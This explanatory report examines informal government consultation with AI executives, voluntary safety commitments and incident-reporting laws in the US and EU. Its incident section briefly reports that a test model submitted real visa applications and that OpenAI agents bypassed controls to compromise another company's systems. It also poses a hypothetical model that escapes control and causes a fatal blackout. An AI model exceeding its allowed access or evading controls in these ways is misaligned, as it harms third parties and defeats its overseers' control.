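# AI executives as a channel for government input on frontier AI safety: the record of informal consultation and voluntary commitments

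## What is informal consultation with AI executives, and how can its results be judged?

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump had a closed-door lunch at the White House with the leaders of several of the largest American AI companies. Afterwards, he told reporters that he and the executives had signed an agreement on AI safety, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The agreement was voluntary, though Trump said it would be "morally binding", according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

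Informal consultation with AI executives means meetings, calls and messages between officials and company leaders that no law requires and that need not leave a public record. Governments often use it to try to influence the safety of advanced AI systems. The term comes from the study of regulation. *Background Document on Public Consultation*, a staff paper by Rodrigo and Andrés Amo from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), defines it as "discretionary, ad hoc, and unstandardised contacts between regulators and interest groups". Rodrigo and Andrés Amo write that it is fast and flexible but has limited transparency and accountability, since the official alone chooses whom to hear. British regulators treat it as normal, while Americans tend to see it as a breach of equal access.

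The OECD paper describes a regulator who gathers information while preparing a rule. Officials who talk to AI companies also want information, because the companies know things about unreleased models that no government knows. But often the officials want the company to do something as well, and often nobody is preparing a rule.

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and only a few companies build it. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024), which reproduces the promises AI companies made at the summit, gives a near-official definition of the term. It covers models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models. This threshold rises as models improve, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one now.

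A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government that carries no penalty of its own if the company breaks it. Such promises have a longer history in environmental policy. FEEM's *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, a collection from an Italian research foundation, sorts them into unilateral commitments by firms, agreements that firms negotiate with public authorities, and public schemes that an agency designs and firms may join. AI commitments don't fit neatly into these categories, because a company signs one as a statement of its own intentions, but an official has usually asked for it and may have negotiated the wording. The extent of the negotiation matters because a firm that writes its promise alone has good reason to promise what it already planned to do.

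### Who takes part

Government participants include heads of government and their close staff, cabinet departments, security agencies, and the institutes that test models. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The British one is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until the same year. Companies send their chief executives, policy staff, or researchers from the teams that test models and build safeguards.

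Leader-level talks and technical contact between staff serve different purposes, and in April 2026 both were under way over the same model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had announced Mythos, a model it described as better than human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, reported that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, planned to sound out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. UK AISI had evaluated the model and found that it could exploit poorly defended systems.

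A chief of staff and a chief executive can agree in a meeting to delay a release or end a quarrel, but they need testers to measure how well a model can break into a network. The testers, in turn, have no authority to commit either side to act on the result. The White House official who described the Wiles meeting to Boak and O'Brien similarly stressed that any new technology the government might use would need a period of technical evaluation.

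### The forms of contact

Of the forms of informal consultation, private calls leave the least record. About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology chiefs by phone about the security of AI models and the response to cyberattacks. The call included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent Alphabet, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the heads of two security firms, according to Varghese (2026) in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*.

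Group meetings usually have an announced purpose. In December 2025, representatives of 24 technology companies met the energy secretary and other officials to discuss a presidential order on the use of AI in science (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*). Safety was not the stated subject, and it often isn't. The same people meet about energy, chips and government contracts, and safety can come up briefly at any of these meetings.

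In a closed forum, officials show companies a text that the public does not see. On 4 August 2026, the White House brought in OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others to go through a framework for government review of frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. Fortune reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

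An advisory board is more regular, with a mandate, named members and, on paper, a schedule of meetings. The clearest American case is the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in April 2024 to advise its secretary on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The 22 members included Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Nadella and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, as well as a governor, a mayor and the heads of an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor. Lincoln Daily News' *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board* reported plans for quarterly meetings.

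The Department of Homeland Security's founding notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), described the board's duties as "solely advisory in nature". The secretary cited the sensitivity of the subject in exempting the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires such bodies to meet in public and open their records. Even this fairly formal body therefore had the same main weakness as a phone call, in that outsiders had no right to know what its members told the secretary.

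In November 2024 the department released a voluntary framework that came out of the board members' discussions. Among other things, it recommended that AI developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessment of the riskier ones, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS releases secure AI for critical infrastructure framework*. Some of the executives who advised on the framework thus ran companies it addressed. Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary at the time, said the framework would go a long way "if widely adopted".

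The board closed before anyone could find out. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the acting secretary ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, according to a letter of protest from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). The members were about nine months into two-year terms. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board with effect from 7 March. The board was one of eight bodies listed in the notice, which cited an order to shrink the federal bureaucracy and gave no reason specific to AI. When a channel depends on an official's discretion, that official's successor can close it, however good the advice is.

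Executives still sit on such bodies. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology includes Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, who had also been on the homeland security board. The council was due to meet on 6 November 2026 and, according to the announcement, would advise Trump's new AI task force. According to Sunil (2026), in *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*, the administration cancelled the meeting, and the Energy Department briefly posted a new date on its website before withdrawing that too.

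When such talks succeed, they produce signed pledges and testing agreements. The Seoul commitments are a pledge. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates them to 21 May 2024, and more companies joined later. Testing agreements are narrower and more practical. For example, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models for CAISI to assess before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

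### Two directions of influence

In any of these settings, officials may influence company decisions, as when a company delays a model because a minister asked, and executives may influence government decisions. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asked companies for early access to their models. The order set a voluntary review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that Politico called this the AI industry's "latest victory". It is plausible that the companies brought about the change, but this is a journalist's interpretation, not an established fact.

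Rodrigo and Andrés Amo distinguish consultation from lobbying by who makes contact, which in consultation is the agency. They concede that the line is hard to draw, and with AI executives it seems nearly useless, because knowing who sent the invitation is little help in working out who persuaded whom. The White House hosted the September lunch, but the idea for the accord came out of a conversation involving Zuckerberg, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), even though the accord looks at first like a concession by the companies to the president. The source said Zuckerberg had begun thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before.

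Officials can pressure a company without using any legal power, a practice that Americans call jawboning. Anthropic had reason to think about this when Wiles asked to talk, because two months earlier Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defense secretary had sought to declare the company a supply chain risk. Companies can also influence officials, which raises the worry of regulatory capture, in which a policy comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

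Evidence that consultation works in one direction does not show that it works in the other. An executive who can get a presidential order softened has shown that the president listens, but not that the executive would take a safety request from the government back to the company and act on it even when doing so disadvantages the company.

### Four tests

When officials have asked a company for something, four questions help to judge what came of it:

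1. Did the request reach the people who decide?
2. Did the company's conduct change?
3. Would it have changed anyway?
4. Can an outsider check?

A consultation can be judged partly by whether the government's request reached the right people. That is easy to establish when the chief executive is on the phone, but harder when the government meets with staff. Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* that the White House invited company staffers to the August session, and staffers may have to persuade their superiors before anything happens. The government must also have made a request. Vance and Bessent reportedly asked questions, but asking companies about security is different from asking them for more of it.

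Conduct means actions such as postponing a release, running a test, or giving outside examiners access. A new policy document is weaker evidence, since a company can publish one and carry on as before.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the conduct would have changed anyway. Suppose a company that already pays an outside firm to audit its safety controls signs a promise to have them audited. When the audit report arrives a year later, the company has kept its word, but the promise has changed nothing. The September accord raises this problem. It commits the signatories to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and the Associated Press noted that the companies already took some of the measures in some form or had promised them before.

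Such a promise may still be useful. A company under pressure from competitors might otherwise have dropped its audits, and a public signature could make dropping them more embarrassing. But that effect would be very hard to observe, because the company would just continue its audits as before.

Timing also does not show whether officials influenced a company's decision. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release and gave it to around 40 large organisations shortly after the call with Vance and Bessent, amid what the company described as continuing discussions with the government. Anthropic's own explanation was the danger of the model's hacking abilities, which would have been a reason for caution even without the call. The officials and the danger may both have played a part, and Varghese reports nothing that would show how much each contributed.

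Dates can rule out effects, because a practice that began before a promise cannot be its result. Promises to do something specific that no company had done before are better tests of influence than promises of "robust internal controls". Comparing signatories with firms that did not sign would be better still, but the industry is small, and few comparable firms remain when six of its largest companies sign the same text.

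### What outsiders can know

The public learns about private talks mostly from anonymous sources. Boak and O'Brien relied on one White House official for the planned meeting with Amodei, and Schwartz and Palazzolo relied on five people for the August invitation. For the Vance call, Varghese, writing for Reuters, relayed a report by the broadcaster CNBC. Anthropic declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. This does not make the reports false, but a source inside a company or the White House may want to make someone look influential, and readers cannot allow for that motive without knowing who the source is.

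Accounts can also differ on basic points. Schwartz and Palazzolo described the August framework as complete, but Forlini wrote that the companies reviewed a current draft and that it was unclear whether the text was final. The White House could have settled the question by publishing the document. Secrecy may be justified where a text describes how officials test for dangerous abilities, though Forlini could not establish whether national security was the reason here. Whatever the reason, outsiders cannot check whether a company follows the terms without seeing them.

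Public commitments are easier to study than informal consultation, but the evidence on them is also weaker than it appears. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most systematic scoring of the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. It rates companies on 30 indicators, using only information that the companies themselves had released. Only one of the commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish such information, and the study acknowledges that a company might keep its word and leave no public trace. Companies may also have shared some of the missing information with governments or one another and not been free to disclose it on their own. The scores therefore measure disclosure, so a company with a low score may have behaved well, while one with a high score may have a well-written policy that its engineers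 ignore.

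## How does a private understanding differ from a formal rule?

An official and a chief executive can reach a private understanding without any of the steps an American agency usually follows to make a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking. (American lawyers reserve "formal rulemaking" for a rarer procedure with trial-like hearings.) The agency finds a legal basis, publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone, answers them and issues a final text, which courts can review and officials can enforce with penalties. In doing so, it has to record much of what outsiders cannot learn about private talks, including what it first wanted and why it changed its mind.

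The US government once began such a procedure for frontier AI. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. It would have required companies to report quarterly on their training of very large models and to answer the bureau's questions about security and safety tests. The bureau never issued a final rule, but the proposal still shows what the procedure requires.

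### From legal authority to penalty

An agency can make a rule only if Congress has given it the power. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about the country's industrial capacity, and on an order President Biden signed in October 2023. It was debatable whether a law about industrial capacity covers the results of AI safety tests, and a company could have made that challenge in court. An official needs no statute to phone a chief executive and ask for something, which is probably one reason American officials so often ask. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that Congress has passed no law specifically for companies that develop highly capable AI.

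The agency then publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with the legal basis and either the proposed text or a description of the issues. Anyone could therefore read that the bureau wanted to cover models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A private understanding often has no text, and the nearest equivalent to a published proposal is a draft that officials show to the companies they invite, as the White House did in August 2026.

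Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, and the agency must consider what they send. The Act sets no minimum comment period, and the bureau allowed 30 days. When talks are private, a smaller competitor or a hospital that would suffer from a cyberattack may not know they took place.

Agencies also have to give reasons for their rules, including when they weaken one. The Act requires only a concise statement of a rule's basis and purpose, but courts expect the agency to answer significant objections. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a requirement that cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not adequately explained the repeal. Presidents do not have this duty, so nobody had to publish a reason for the shorter review period in Trump's order of June 2026.

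A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication and binds every company it covers, including those that objected, while a private understanding applies only to the companies that agree to it. A developer that accepts a month's delay for testing therefore loses that time to any rival that does not.

People harmed by a rule can ask a court to set it aside if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily. An advocacy group can sometimes sue because a rule is too weak. Courts can rarely review a request made in a phone call. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a reviewable agency action must complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences, and a request that a company can refuse usually does neither.

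The last difference is in penalties. Under the Defense Production Act, a person who wilfully refuses to supply information can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Breaking a private understanding carries no legal penalty, and neither does breaking the September accord. But a company that breaks a private understanding may lose government contracts worth far more than $10,000, and officials can take that business away without first proving the breach in court.

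Rules and requests are not always easy to tell apart. Agencies may skip notice and comment for good cause, such as an emergency, and they publish much non-binding guidance. Officials also sometimes describe as a duty something that is legally hard to distinguish from a request. On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the task force that follows up the accord announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the statement left penalties and enforcement unclear. The task force held its first formal meeting six days later and discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling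 incidents, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

### Private contacts with officials

Companies can still talk to officials in private during a rulemaking. Lawyers call these talks ex parte contacts, and two decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington set out most of what American law requires for such contacts.

*Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) concerned limits on the films and sports that pay-television services could show. After the Federal Communications Commission published its proposals, broadcasters, cable companies and others lobbied the commissioners privately. The judges would not accept one record for the public and the court and another for insiders. They held that once an agency has published a proposal, the officials who will decide should refuse to discuss it privately with interested parties. If such a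 conversation does happen, the agency should put a summary in the public file.

Other judges soon narrowed this in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a case about limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power stations. After the comment period had closed, Environmental Protection Agency officials met coal interests, senators, President Carter's staff and Carter himself. An environmental group argued that these meetings had tainted the rule, but the court upheld it. The agency had to put documents of central relevance in the public file, but it did not have to record every conversation with the White House, because a president must be able to supervise the executive branch. The rule still had to rest on evidence in the public file. An executive who persuades the president to press an agency may therefore leave no record of the conversation, but the agency will still have to defend the resulting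 rule with evidence that others can examine.

A 1977 case, *Action for Children's Television v. FCC*, is closer to the position of AI companies. A campaign group had asked the commission to restrict advertising in children's programmes. The chairman met the broadcasters' trade association privately, the association tightened its own advertising code, and the commission decided it needed no rule. The judges thought the commission was impolitic not to invite comments on the industry's offer, but they did not find this unlawful. A regulator may therefore accept a voluntary promise instead of making a rule after a private meeting.

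In all three cases an agency was at least considering a rule. Even the judges in *Home Box Office* mostly did not restrict conversations held before a rule was proposed. Officials and AI executives have usually met when no agency was preparing a rule on frontier safety, so the duty to record their talks did not apply.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, from which the homeland security secretary exempted the AI board, applies even when the government is not making a rule. It covers a group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Such a committee must have a charter and a balanced membership, and must open its meetings and records to the public.

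Whether a group of AI executives falls under the Act depends mainly on whether officials want its collective advice. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), a dispute over the Clinton administration's work on health care, the Washington appeals court said that only an organised group with a fixed membership and a specific purpose counts as an advisory committee, not a collection of individuals who each give their own opinion. So a president can have lunch with six chief executives and hear what each of them thinks without having to open the meeting to the public. If the same six met every month and sent the president joint recommendations, the Act would probably apply.

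Officials can also keep the executives off the membership list. Vice President Cheney's energy task force formally consisted of officials, though critics alleged that industry figures had taken part in its work. Under *In re Cheney* (2005), outsiders become members only if they have a vote or a veto over the committee's decisions. The AI task force, whose leaders are all officials, can therefore consult executives as often as it likes. As a side effect, the Act gives officials who want to avoid its duties a reason to keep their talks with companies irregular and unstructured.

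### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may try to persuade a company or criticise it in public. But the First Amendment bars them from using threats to make a private company suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban themselves.

This rule comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission on youth morality sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, although every step was formally voluntary.

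The Court applied the same reasoning to a financial regulator in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services. The gun-rights group alleged that she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that the department would be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. To identify coercion, courts consider factors such as the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, any mention of consequences, and whether the company took the message as a threat. In 2025, however, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because earlier cases had not made it clear enough that such conduct was unlawful.

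In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held by six votes to three that the plaintiffs could not sue, because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgement, had caused particular removals or was likely to cause more. It therefore did not decide whether the officials had gone too far. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had often begun before the officials contacted them. It is difficult to tell whether officials changed an AI company's conduct for the same reason, and the *Murthy* plaintiffs could not prove such influence even with access to many of the officials' emails.

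These cases are about speech, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects an AI model or its release. *Vullo* would be a close precedent if officials pressed a company to stop a chatbot from expressing certain political views. It would be a more distant one if they asked a company to postpone a release while government testers check a model's hacking skills. The task force's demand for incident reports is harder to classify. Its leaders warned that late notification would "not be tolerated", and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate the companies. The warning and the FTC's power both suggest a threat, but the officials wanted facts about accidents and were not trying to silence anyone. A company that objected would also have to sue a government whose goodwill it needs.

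### How a voluntary promise acquires legal force

The most direct way to enforce such a promise is through consumer protection law. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it generally treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A promise made to a government can fall under this rule once the company repeats it to the public. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about who could see their information, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. This sequence is typical because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek a fine if the company violates it.

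The FTC is now investigating AI companies under the same power. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that an agency spokesperson had confirmed the demands and that the investigation began in the summer of 2026, before the accord and the task force. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the demands went out on 14 October, run to more than 50 pages each, and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Executives who might otherwise have discussed safety with officials informally would now have to answer under legal compulsion.

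An FTC investigation does not establish that a company broke the law. Deception law punishes misleading statements, so the FTC could act if a company hid known weaknesses or described safeguards that did not work, but a company that promises little runs less risk. Lawyers will therefore advise a chief executive to sign up to "appropriate measures" and to avoid dates and numbers, which makes the promise less useful to everyone else.

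A contract can also make a voluntary commitment binding. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, and a pledge to a government usually doesn't meet that requirement. But if a company wants to sell AI to the government, the agency buying it can write the same promise into the terms of purchase. If the company breaks the promise, the agency can cancel the contract or claim damages. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

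Legislators can also turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty, as California did with *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) in 2025. By then the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks that state which model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do about them. The legislature acknowledged this in its findings but concluded that some companies' reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and comply with it. The developer may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, and it can face a penalty if it breaks its own framework.

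SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks but lets them decide what those frameworks contain. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can also lawfully change its framework, even to weaken a policy it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

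New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) reports that all three states require incident reports from frontier developers and published frameworks from the largest ones, and that Illinois' SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit. The audit lets someone outside the company check whether it followed its own policy. California has since enacted laws that provide for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

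The European Union instead attached a voluntary code to an existing law. The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but in broad terms. Independent experts then wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that fills in the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help industry comply with the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show by other means that it does, so refusing gives it much less freedom than refusing a White House pledge would.

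SB 53 contains a less obvious way for voluntary federal guidance to become binding on companies. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document on incident reporting, even a guidance document, as an alternative to the state's own requirements if it is about as strict or stricter. A company that chooses this option and then fails to follow the federal document violates California law.

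### Who must hear about a serious incident?

Suppose a company discovers on a Monday morning that one of its frontier models, sold in the United States and Europe, has escaped its operators' control. The model has broken into an electricity company's network and caused a long blackout, and a patient on a home ventilator has died.

| | Who must be told | Deadline | Maximum penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
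| Bare pledge | Whoever the pledge names, if anyone | Whatever the pledge states, often nothing | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; also a suitable public authority if there is imminent danger to life | 15 days; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
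| EU AI Act with code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 days for critical infrastructure under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If the company knew the essential facts at once, its report would be due in Brussels on Wednesday and in New York on Thursday. It would be due in California on the Tuesday two weeks later, or sooner if the model still endangered lives. Under a pledge alone, the company could decide whom to tell.

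Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that turned the December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act into its final text. The amendments matched several definitions to California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to the financial services department, which Vullo used to run, instead of the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The department will also have power to make rules for AI developers. The attorney general can enforce the law, but members of the public cannot sue under it, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* lists the penalties.

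The European deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure after becoming aware of it. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows ten days after a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The voluntary code sets these deadlines, but the duty to report comes from the EU AI Act itself. In November 2025 the Commission added a reporting template, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The Commission has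 been able to fine these providers only since August 2026.

The fines differ more than the deadlines do. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, a 3% fine is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its penalty applies only to those above the revenue threshold, and only the attorney general can seek it in court.

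Deadlines also depend on when the clock starts. California counts from when the incident is discovered. Under New York's law as Hochul signed it, the 72 hours run from when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). A company that investigates slowly could therefore report long after the incident and still meet New York's deadline.

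The most important difference is what counts as an incident. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and went to the real one when the practice version failed to load. Nobody processed the applications, and nobody was hurt. California's reporting law, SB 53, covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen models, and harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The visa applications fit none of these categories, so the law apparently did not require a report.

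A break-in during the summer is harder to classify. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had bypassed internal controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether SB 53 covers such an event depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer judges both questions first. Europe has a similar problem because the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*.

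The task force's informal demand goes further than the statutes because it covers incidents of any severity and requires immediate disclosure. In Anthropic's case, the officials also wanted the company to inform the public. But the demand carries no penalty, and nobody has defined what counts as an incident. A formal duty to report, however, does not mean that the public finds out what happened. California's reports are exempt from its public records law, and outsiders will get only a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027. LaRoche points out that the state laws also don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a company must keep.

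### The case for informality

Speed is the usual argument for private talks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average. A new AI model can be out of date in less than a year. No agency could have written a rule in the week or so between the call from Vance and Bessent and the announcement of Mythos. Supporters of rules can answer that an agency may act without notice in an emergency, and that a standing rule would already have applied before the call. This answer is stronger for risks that officials can foresee, such as a model with dangerous hacking skills, than for surprises.

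A company that has found a way to break into power stations should not describe it in a public comment, but a formal rule can keep such information confidential. SB 53 combines a legal duty to report with confidential handling of the reports. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Officials who keep a discussion informal because the subject is sensitive could often have had both confidentiality and a binding duty.

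Officials' need for technical knowledge is a good reason to talk to companies, but it does not explain why the talks should end in a promise instead of a rule. Officials need what developers know about unreleased models, and a researcher will probably speak more openly in a conversation than in a document that lawyers have checked. Rulemaking can collect expertise through comments, but commenters choose what to disclose and mostly write to defend a position. *Sierra Club v. Costle* shows that officials can talk to companies and still make a rule.

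Voluntary texts also have the advantage of being easier to revise. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that may soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. A state department must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can make them. The European arrangement avoids much of this problem by keeping the duty in the law and putting the details in a code that is easier to change. But a developer that is free to revise a voluntary promise when the science changes can also revise it when a competitor gets ahead.

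### The case against it

Critics object that the public has no voice in private talks, although it bears much of the risk. Defenders reply that elected leaders represent the public and that notice and comment doesn't give everyone equal influence either. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that US agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted. Regulatory capture is thus possible under either procedure. But researchers could carry out that study only because the comments and the proposed and final versions of each rule were public, so they could not do the same for private talks.

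Officials could fill this gap in the record fairly easily by publishing a summary of who attended the meetings and what they asked for. Nothing forbids this, and the signed pledges show that governments publish when they want to. The Freedom of Information Act is a poor substitute because it does not cover the president's closest staff and lets agencies withhold business information that a company gave them in confidence.

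Officials can punish a company that breaks its word, including through contracts, investigations and public criticism, but people harmed by the broken promise have almost no remedy. Informal punishment is also unpredictable. A company can suffer it over an unrelated quarrel, or escape it by being on good terms with the White House, and neither outcome gives companies much reason to keep safety promises in particular.

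Voluntary arrangements are easy to reverse, as the end of the homeland security board showed, and unfinished rules are about as easy to reverse. Trump revoked the order behind the 2024 reporting rule on his first day back in office, and the bureau never finished the rule. If the bureau had issued a final version, the new administration would have needed another round of notice and comment to repeal it, with reasons that could survive a challenge in court. State laws are more durable still, but SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it, so a single act of Congress could undo it.

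## Did companies keep their 2023 promises to the White House?

In 2023, fifteen companies signed eight promises on AI safety that the Biden administration had sought, and Apple signed them a year later. By the end of 2024, the sixteen companies had published evidence of doing roughly half of what they promised. The largest developers had published the most evidence, and some of the later signatories had published very little. The effect of the promises is harder to judge, because some of the evidence describes things the companies were doing before they signed.

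### From the May meeting to the signed text

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, so any requests the officials made went to people who could decide on them. The participant list published by the White House (2023) includes Altman, Amodei and Nadella among the executives, and the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and the president's chief of staff among the officials.

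Their request seems to have been fairly open. President Biden came in briefly and told the executives he hoped they could "educate us" about what was most needed to protect society, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The two sides agreed that safeguards needed more work and that the executives would keep talking to the administration. GovConWire's *Vice President Kamala Harris, Tech Industry CEOs Meet to Discuss AI Safety* reported that Harris said afterwards she looked forward to the follow-up "in the weeks to come".

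Eleven weeks later, on 21 July, the administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien thought the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. The drafts exchanged between the administration and the companies have not become public, so outsiders cannot tell who proposed which commitment or what officials wanted but failed to get.

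Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as something to do now while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its own AI product. Elon Musk's xAI never publicly signed, and FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* could not establish whether the White House had asked it to.

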